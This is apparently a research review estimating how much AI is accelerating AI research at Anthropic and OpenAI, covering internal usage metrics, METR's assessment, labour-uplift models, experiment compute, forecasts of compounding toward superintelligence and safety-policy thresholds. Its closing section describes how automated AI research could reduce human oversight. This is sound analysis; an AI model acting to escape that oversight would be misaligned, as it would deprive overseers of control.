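The 76% success rate on open-ended tasks, up from 26% six months earlier, comes from the same report. A Claude instance judges each session and counts it as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. In one example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little guidance, and in about two hours it found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

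The success rate can't be converted into time saved, because a session with one trivial correction counts as a failure even if it saved a day. The mix of tasks also changes. Staff who trust Claude more may give it harder problems, which would hide some of its improvement. They may also get better at explaining problems and recognising which ones suit Claude, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same.

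In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If that 26% took people no time and everything else took as long as before, labour uplift would be about 1.35. But people may still spend time on work that Claude leads, and Claude also helps with the rest, so the true uplift could be lower or much higher.

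### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as a workday, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock.

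The 3.1 agent days per human day measure time spent working, so adding them to the human day doesn't show that OpenAI does four times as much research. An agent that spends eight hours making no progress counts as much as one that finds an important bug in that time. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall to about 1.6 unless researchers gave it more to do.

Spending on agents has the same limitation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some were using up to $23,000 worth. OpenAI separately reported that median agent use in its research department, measured in tokens, grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Researchers evidently find agents worth using, but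 their output almost certainly didn't grow 56-fold.

A count of experiments is closer to research output. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. But labour uplift is defined at a fixed supply of experiment compute, and OpenAI points out that its compute also grew significantly. Suppose experiments per researcher tripled while compute per researcher doubled, and researchers would have used the extra compute to run twice as many experiments even without AI. AI would then account for a factor of only 1.5. Even that could overstate the benefit if researchers put less thought into each experiment because experiments had become easier to start.

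OpenAI also classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. But the classification counts tokens, and a plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out. A single paragraph of advice from an agent could persuade a team to abandon a project, affecting months of work.

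OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at their tasks and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of interventions doesn't show how much time they took. A researcher who gives a five-minute hint on a six-hour task still saves nearly six hours, but one who spends three hours guiding the agent saves only three. OpenAI also excluded sessions with unclear outcomes, which may include much of the research that is hardest to judge.

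OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looks at where agents remain unreliable. Agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people delegated to them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed about 75% of the time on complex code for inference, the running of trained models. The work agents fail at is another weak link. Researchers chose what to delegate, so the 46% may not apply to the rest of their work.

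OpenAI's most telling records may be those that show researchers asking other teams for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other channel that took over. Better infrastructure might explain part of this. But if agents now answer the questions, they save time for both the person who would have asked and the colleague who would have helped. A count of code or tokens would miss that saved time.

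OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

### From eight times the code to labour uplift

In a METR note from July 2026, Kwa tried to calculate labour uplift from Anthropic's code figure. The calculation again uses the CES function, but the inputs are now code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up only the coding, and that each new line of code is as useful as an old one. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

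In the Cobb-Douglas case,

U = M^β

where U is labour uplift, M is the factor by which code output grew, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is 2.83.

For other elasticities of substitution, Kwa needs one more quantity, g, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. It differs from M because researchers may spend more or less time coding once it gets faster. The model gives two equations:

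U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic reported M but not g. For any value of σ, the two equations determine both g and U.

| Elasticity σ between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

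The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. When σ is low, extra code helps little without more of the other work, so researchers spend less of their time coding. To produce eight times the code in that reduced time, they need AI to make coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for everything else. When σ is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough for the same increase in code.

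The effects offset each other this closely partly by luck, because they cancel almost exactly when M is near e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is 8. Still, the result is a reason to prefer code output to coding speed as evidence. If we knew only that coding had become 8 times as fast, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 2.2 to 4.5.

The code figure also rules out the most pessimistic case, in which code and other work are strict complements. In that case, researchers could use at most twice as much code, however quickly they wrote it, so a rational researcher would not write eight times as much.

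Instead of assuming that AI speeds up all code equally, Kwa's second version assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, low-stakes code now goes 23 times as fast, high-stakes code goes 2.8 times as fast, and uplift is 2.5. Other plausible splits give 2.3 to 2.7. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. This could be too low because AI also helps with work other than coding. If that work went 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.2.

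### Is the extra code worth as much?

The weakest assumption in Kwa's inference is that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's first trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and their changes contained 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. If so, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and the second version of the model gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

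Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more of the increase than this. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, output per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, so most of the later growth should be real. But Kwa concedes that code may also get longer when researchers no longer have time to read it.

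Some of the new code works but is barely useful. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a visual map of the tasks in a project, or redo a project's whole statistical analysis for a single check. The CES model allows for some of this, because it assumes that each extra piece of code adds less value. Kwa also argues that such code can't be worthless. If AI makes it 25 times as fast to write, it must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code, or researchers would do better to write core code by hand. This assumes that researchers spend their time rationally, but some may write code with AI simply because it is fun.

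Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one measure. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Rush is also less sure whom the figure covers. Anthropic's programmers work on products as well as research, and Kwa accepts that research would be speeding up less if the gains were mostly outside research.

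The assumption that researchers spent half their time coding matters just as much. Kwa considers it very uncertain but doesn't vary it. The next table varies it, using the Cobb-Douglas formula.

| Real increase in code | Coding took 30% of time | Coding took 50% | Coding took 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (every line counts) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 (Kwa's correction for length) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
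| 2.5 (Rush's suggestion) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Even if all of the extra code is useful, uplift is above 2 only if coding used to take more than a third of researchers' time. Kwa's conclusion is therefore reasonable but far from secure. An uplift close to 1 is hard to defend, though, because it would require nearly all of the extra code to be useless or coding to have been a minor part of the job.

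Anthropic could narrow this range with data it already has. It could take samples of old and new code, have a model remove every line that isn't needed, and compare how much remains. It could also check how much of the new code anyone still uses a few months later.

### Better measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Some are tests and surveys, and others concern safety and human oversight. Four come from company records and are directly relevant to the speedup.

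| Measure | Change that would suggest more help from AI | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Less time on coding and experiments, more on directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| How the company divides its compute | A larger share for its own AI agents | Less demand from customers, more efficient models |
| Capital share, or compute as a percentage of research spending | A rising share | Larger training runs, dearer chips, waste |
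| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the best and the rest | Funding, hiring conditions, a change of strategy |

Time records would improve an estimate like Kwa's the most. The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI is β, and the elasticity, σ, could be calculated from the share they spend now. If Anthropic's researchers now code for a sixth of their time, σ is about 0.5, and if they code for five sixths, it is about 2. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. It would miss thinking done away from the computer, and employees might object to it. Software installed now also can't measure how researchers spent their time before AI.

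The capital share is easier to calculate because companies already track what they spend on researchers and compute. As AI takes over work from people, a larger share of the research budget should go to compute. Suppose a company spends $100 million on researchers and $200 million on compute, a capital share of 67%. If it spends another $100 million on running AI agents, the share rises to 75%. But the share would rise just as much if the company spent that $100 million on a larger training run, which adds no research labour.

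A breakdown of compute would distinguish these cases and show changes that don't appear in the total. In August 2026 OpenAI placed security restrictions on Astra, its most capable class of models, and in the following week the compute used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%. OpenAI moved most of the freed compute to other models, so the total hardly changed. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the compute a company uses for its own agents with the compute it uses to serve customers, because both grow when the company does. However, companies consider this information highly sensitive, and in 2024 many stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute.

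The number of researchers is the hardest of the four to interpret. A company might need fewer researchers once AI does much of their work. But as long as AI can't do everything, each researcher may become more valuable because they can direct more AI labour, and the company may hire more. A stable headcount is therefore compatible with either a small or a large speedup.

Two of the other measures would fill gaps in what the companies have published. A survey of how AI contributed to major decisions, such as which training runs to start, would be better evidence of AI's role in planning than a token count. A record of defects in AI-written code and analyses would help show how much the extra output is worth.

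OpenAI's November report covers some of this, including what agents cost relative to human labour and how researchers divide their time. But all such records may be poor indicators of when progress takes off. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last task holding back research would barely change the measures but might make progress much faster.

### Disputes that data may not settle

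Even complete records might leave experts divided about where the speedup leads. At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues found that people with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups pictured AI research differently, so each could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other.

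The workshop discussed several scenarios. In one, AI raises research productivity by 20% at first, then tenfold and more as it takes over more tasks. In a variant, AI still takes over the tasks, but discoveries come too slowly to sustain the growth. In another, some tasks are hard to automate and limit the pace of everything else. In the last, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain central even if research moves very fast.

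All of these are compatible with a rising share of automated work. People who expect an explosion think each newly automated task helps to automate the next. Sceptics reply that companies have automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that success with these only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. The two sides would also disagree about OpenAI's finding that agents do little high-level planning. Those who expect an explosion would see planning as the last task left to automate, while sceptics would see it as the task that will keep progress at a human pace. If no bottleneck has appeared yet, there may be none, or it may not have started to slow progress.

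Some records could still provide evidence for one view over another. Records showing that researchers keep taking on new kinds of work that AI can't do would support the view that people will remain central. Toner and colleagues also suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI with the compute used for those designed mainly by people, which would show how much a company trusts AI's research taste.

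Their warning is mainly about forecasts. With good records of time, compute and work quality, two people could agree that AI doubles researchers' output today even if they disagree about whether it will ever choose good research directions. The workshop participants agreed that collecting such evidence would be highly valuable.

Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues describe these disclosures as patchy, partly because the details are commercially sensitive and companies may prefer numbers that attract investors. Legal requirements could help, but strict ones might make companies more guarded in their informal conversations with officials. Giving outside experts access to internal records avoids some of these problems. METR had such access at Anthropic in October 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,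 and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

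## Has AI progress sped up because of AI?

Another way to estimate the speedup is to measure how fast a company's finished models are improving, compare that pace with an earlier one, and subtract the part of the difference that other causes explain. The remainder is the estimate of AI's effect. This method avoids having to decide what a line of code or an agent's workday is worth, but it requires a scale on which a point means the same thing in both periods and a complete list of the other causes.

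### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR used this method at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

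METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) instead compares the present pace with that of "a year ago", and Cotra compares it with the previous twelve months. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both give METR's 19-month period. If Anthropic's pace was steady throughout those 19 months, the choice of baseline makes little difference.

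| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 divided by the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main figure means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. METR's trend line since October 2025 rises by about 29 AECI points a year, so the earlier line must have risen by about 15.

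A second figure supports this. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2.

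The lower figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes only from correcting that error. It also suggests that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to real progress.

METR bases its conclusion mainly on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and to avoid helping other developers it removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that AECI is only the part of its case it was allowed to publish, and that the full case is stronger. That may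 be right, but METR also considers much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

METR disclosed some reasons for caution about that judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

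### A steeper line or a single jump?

METR's main analysis compares the slopes of two straight lines, but a one-time jump can look like a steeper slope. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year, and one year it releases an unusually large model that adds an extra 10 points. The models gain 25 points that year, so progress appears to be 1.7 times as fast, but the next year they gain 15 again.

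Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, could have been such a jump. Mowshowitz grants that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, because their scores continue the steep climb. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

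A mixture of the two remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with other trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. If so, progress did accelerate, but the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's main figure.

The ratio of two slopes also depends on the scale of the index. If a point gained since October 2025 represents only 53% as much improvement as an earlier point, AECI shows no real acceleration. Nobody has shown that recent points represent so much less improvement. Davidson instead suspects that a moderate rise in the index now adds more research labour than it used to.

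METR points to a related problem, which is that models are reaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. On the S-curve for a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 67%. When scores are high, a few errors in an answer key or a few questions leaked into the training data can therefore change the index a lot.

### Progress had sped up before

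Capability indices had already accelerated in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Epoch AI tested for this acceleration in April 2026, using four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each. The slowest-growing was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

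A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the scores of models up to six months later, then added one more model and repeated this. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but can't establish its exact shape.

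WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

If reasoning models could double the pace of progress in 2024 without much help from AI, something similar might explain Anthropic's acceleration, and nostalgebraist argues that it does. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models showed nothing like it at the time. Anthropic's own trend changed similarly in late 2025, when its slope roughly doubled, with the line about straight before and after. Each company has sped up once, rather than the industry's frontier speeding up twice to four times its original pace. Anthropic may have been later to use reinforcement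 learning for reasoning on a large scale.

This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. OpenAI had already sped up during much of the baseline period, which made the industry's earlier trend steeper and the later speedup smaller by comparison.

An acceleration from reinforcement learning might not last. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew about tenfold a year by early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Suppose a company's training compute quadruples from 100 to 400 units in a year, while the part used for reinforcement learning grows 50-fold, from 2 to 100. If the total quadruples again, to 1,600, reinforcement learning compute can grow at most 16-fold, even if it takes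 up the whole total, and after that it can grow only as fast as the total.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. But in the example, total training compute grows fourfold in both years, so a shift towards reinforcement learning could still be the cause even if the total did not grow faster. METR did see how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, and this may be part of the evidence it could not publish.

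### What the 80% means

Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR calls this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as in the baseline period, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI's contribution alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The 1.7 figure is not quite the overall multiplier, which compares Anthropic today with the same company working without AI. Staff already used AI during the baseline period, so the 1.7 leaves out the help they got then. Progress without AI might also have slowed by now because ideas get harder to find. Both would make the overall multiplier higher than 1.7. It would be lower if Anthropic's larger staff and greater compute would have raised the pace even without AI, unless METR's remaining 20% already accounts for that.

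The 80% applies only to the present. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and surveys of Anthropic's staff support this. Staff reported an uplift of about 1.5 during 2025, which by the square-root rule makes software progress 1.2 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. New research also takes months to reach a finished model, so AI can't have caused most of the acceleration when it began.

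On METR's account, then, something other than AI raised the pace in late 2025 and then faded, while AI's help grew by about enough to keep the line roughly straight. This could happen, because reported uplift rose severalfold in 2026 and a one-time gain from reinforcement learning should fade. It would still be a coincidence, which nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't require. METR gives its reasons for preferring AI as the cause in the redacted material.

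METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of AI's effect must therefore come from helping people do their research.

### Did experiment compute cause the acceleration?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but researchers also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in this experiment compute is included.

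The calculation uses Redwood Research's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They have more ideas to test, so each additional chip becomes more valuable, and the company buys chips until the last one is worth only what it costs. In this formula the value of another chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If the price of chips stays the same, the company restores the old ratio by increasing its experiment compute K-fold as well. Software progress then becomes

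K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the more productive researchers contribute 55% of this and the extra compute contributes 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives the final step. Tadepalli applies the split to METR's 80%, which leaves 44% of the acceleration for AI and 36% for compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

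If this is right, researchers need far less help from AI to produce the same acceleration. Doubling the overall pace takes a software multiplier of 2.5. By this formula, that requires a labour uplift of 5.3 if experiment compute is fixed. If experiment compute grows in step, a labour uplift of 2.5 is enough, because the researchers contribute a factor of 1.66 and the compute a factor of 1.51. An uplift of 2.5 is at the bottom of the corrected range from the October staff survey, so METR's result could be right even if the higher answers are wrong.

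Some of METR's interviews support the idea. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another said they were short of ideas and compute but no longer short of code. METR also didn't expect experiment compute to be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can buy more compute whenever it needs to.

The weakest assumption is that additional compute costs no more than before. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, because the company has to find more chips or take them away from training and from serving customers. If the cost of the next chip rises in proportion to E^γ, where E is experiment compute, the company stops buying sooner. AI's share of the effect that researchers and compute have together is then

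(0.55 + γ) / (1 + γ)

The last column of the table multiplies this share by METR's 80%.

| Rise in the cost of additional compute each time compute doubles | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 41% | 70% | 56% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

The claim that AI's share is below half therefore depends on compute staying almost as cheap as the company buys more. If the cost rises by 15% with each doubling, the claim fails. But compute keeps a substantial share even when it becomes much more expensive. Its share would be larger still if labour and compute are complements. According to Barlark, Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the joint effect then stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling.

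Anthropic might have been slow to move its compute. For AI to account for 80% of the joint effect, the company would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe because the company probably reconsiders its compute every month. The exponent of 0.55 is also uncertain. If it were 0.9, compute would matter little, but AI companies seem to spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests a lower exponent. An exponent of one third would cut AI's share of the whole acceleration to 27%.

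All of this is an inference about what Anthropic did, based on what it had reason to do. A yearly record of the compute it uses for experiments would be better evidence. If that compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, it can't explain the change of pace, however large it is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures that the company proposes to share with the public, and one is its allocation of compute, so such a record may become available.

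### Should that compute count as AI's effect?

If the question is how fast Anthropic would progress without AI, the additional compute it bought because of AI uplift should count as AI's effect. Without AI, researchers would have had fewer ideas to test, and the company would not have bought those chips. When this compute is counted, Tadepalli's calculation is compatible with METR's 80%.

The compute should not count when measuring how much more productive AI makes researchers, since labour uplift is defined at a fixed supply of experiment compute. It also shouldn't count when forecasting what would happen if compute stopped growing. Tadepalli's argument matters most for policy, because a limit on research compute would remove part of the acceleration even if companies could use AI as freely as before.

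Anthropic may also have bought compute for reasons unrelated to uplift. Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI, and more revenue pays for more chips. A company growing this quickly might have expanded its experiments just as much even if AI had not sped up its researchers. Compute bought because of revenue growth is a separate cause of faster progress, so the outcome-based method should subtract its effect. Revenue does depend on having good models, but that is a commercial feedback loop that would exist even if AI could do no research.

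Public evidence doesn't show how much of the additional experiment compute was bought in response to AI uplift. METR's 80% is a reasonable guess at the total effect of AI only if most of that compute was, or if there was little additional compute.

### Public records of discovery

If AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic, it might also speed up similar research elsewhere. METR's August 2026 study, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, followed seven public records of algorithmic efficiency and found no clear acceleration in any.

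| Record | Recent progress | Part credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT, speed of training a small language model | Little from January to August 2025, regular since then | Five contributions, a fairly small share |
| CIFAR-10, speed of training an image classifier | Latest acknowledged record about 23% faster than the last | AI set this record |
| Gurobi, a program for scheduling and similar problems | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 | None |
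| MIPLIB, best known solutions to a library of such problems | Largest waves in late 2019 and early 2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 Elo points a year | One patch that made it 0.6% faster |
| Hutter Prize, compression of Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Matrix multiplication, the best proved limit on the work required | Exponent down by 0.0024 since 2010 | None |

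Other kinds of discovery did speed up. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. The number of new mathematics papers in combinatorics doubled between January and July. AI also helped settle three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture.

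Counts can overstate the value of these discoveries, as they do with code. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%. Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so the second figure may still catch up.

The flat records are hard to explain if AI makes all optimisation research much faster. Secrecy inside the companies is one possible explanation. METR also suggests that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in model credits for that purpose, while volunteers produce many of the improvements to programs such as Stockfish. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Fable 5 will help with building frontier language models, so outsiders may be working with weaker tools than its own researchers.

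The records also measure a narrower kind of progress than AECI does. Only NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 involve training neural networks, and both reward speed on a fixed task. Someone who used AI to select better training data or build thousands of reinforcement learning environments could greatly improve a commercial model without setting a record in either contest. Anthropic's models could therefore improve twice as fast while public algorithms improve at their old rate. The records are evidence against a large, general speedup in finding better algorithms, but only weak evidence against the speedup METR reports.

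METR collected the data in August, and some of the series are slow to show a change. Gurobi publishes only one major release a year, so the study could not yet include its figure for 2026.

### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters expected less acceleration than METR reported. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's own team did not expect a substantial one. In April, Greenblatt and Redwood Research thought an uplift of 4 at Anthropic very unlikely. If AI has doubled the overall pace, the uplift has probably passed 4 since then, unless experiment compute contributed much of the increase.

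METR's result is also several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. However, the forecasts of rapid acceleration in METR's 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute remain untested. The survey asked about a threefold acceleration across the field, and a doubling at one company is well short of that.

Forecasters who were surprised by the result can reasonably conclude either that AI helps research more than they thought or that the measurement is too high. Both conclusions seem partly right, since METR itself would not be surprised by Greenblatt's upper figure of 1.3. The AI Futures Project mostly drew the first conclusion when it moved its forecasts forward in November.

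Other estimates made before METR's report were closer. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Mowshowitz criticises forecasters for discounting what AI company staff had been saying. Staff see evidence that outsiders can't, but they also have a commercial interest in fast progress and a record of overestimating how much AI helps them, so some discount was justified.

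### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra argues that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen so quickly. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years of old-style progress per year, and the pace doubles after each further old-style year of progress. Suppose also that superintelligence is four old-style years of progress away, a distance chosen only for illustration. The table shows how long each step takes and the labour uplift the faster pace would require, using Cotra's square-root rule and a two-thirds share for software.

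| Old-style year of progress | Pace compared with the baseline | Time taken | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 months | 6 |
| Second | 4 | 3 months | 30 |
| Third | 8 | 1.5 months | 130 |
| Fourth | 16 | 3 weeks | 550 |

The four steps take a little over 11 months. They would take two years if the pace stayed at twice its old level, and four years if it fell back to that level. The forecast depends much more on compounding than on whether today's pace is exactly 1.9 times the old one.

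Each doubling of the pace requires labour uplift to rise about four- or fivefold, even if ideas don't get harder to find. AI would have to provide that increase in a few months, then do so again in less time. More experiment compute would reduce the uplift required, but companies can't expand their data centres several times over in three months. The calculation also assumes that training runs get shorter as the steps do, and that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to choosing research directions, where AI has shown the least ability.

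Cotra's conclusion therefore holds only if METR's figure is about right, AI is the main cause of the acceleration, and the feedback condition is met. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis. Todd, as quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates a slower path from Anthropic's data on how much research Claude does. On that path, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

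Anthropic's progress does not yet show compounding. If each improvement were shortening the wait for the next, the trend line since October 2025 should curve upwards, but it looks roughly straight. A year of noisy scores could easily hide a gentle curve, and AI's growing help may so far have only replaced whatever first raised the pace. If so, that replacement should be nearly complete by now, and any further growth in uplift should make the line visibly steeper during 2027.

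## How do AI companies turn the speedup into a threshold?

An AI company's safety policy usually names levels of capability at which the company will take extra precautions, and some policies now include a level for AI that speeds up AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes two ways such a speedup could be dangerous. The speedup could bring threats forward, leaving less time to prepare defences, and it could reduce human oversight of the research.

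In February 2026, Anthropic tested for this danger by asking whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR thought this test could miss a large speedup. In July, Anthropic changed its threshold to cover a speedup that doesn't replace anyone.

### Anthropic's threshold

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the terms of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could stand in for all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold, without any such model, if three things are true of its pace of progress:

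- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would make in two years at the baseline pace.
- AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it will probably bring even greater acceleration.

This threshold applies to overall progress, and the policy warns against confusing it with a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace takes a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

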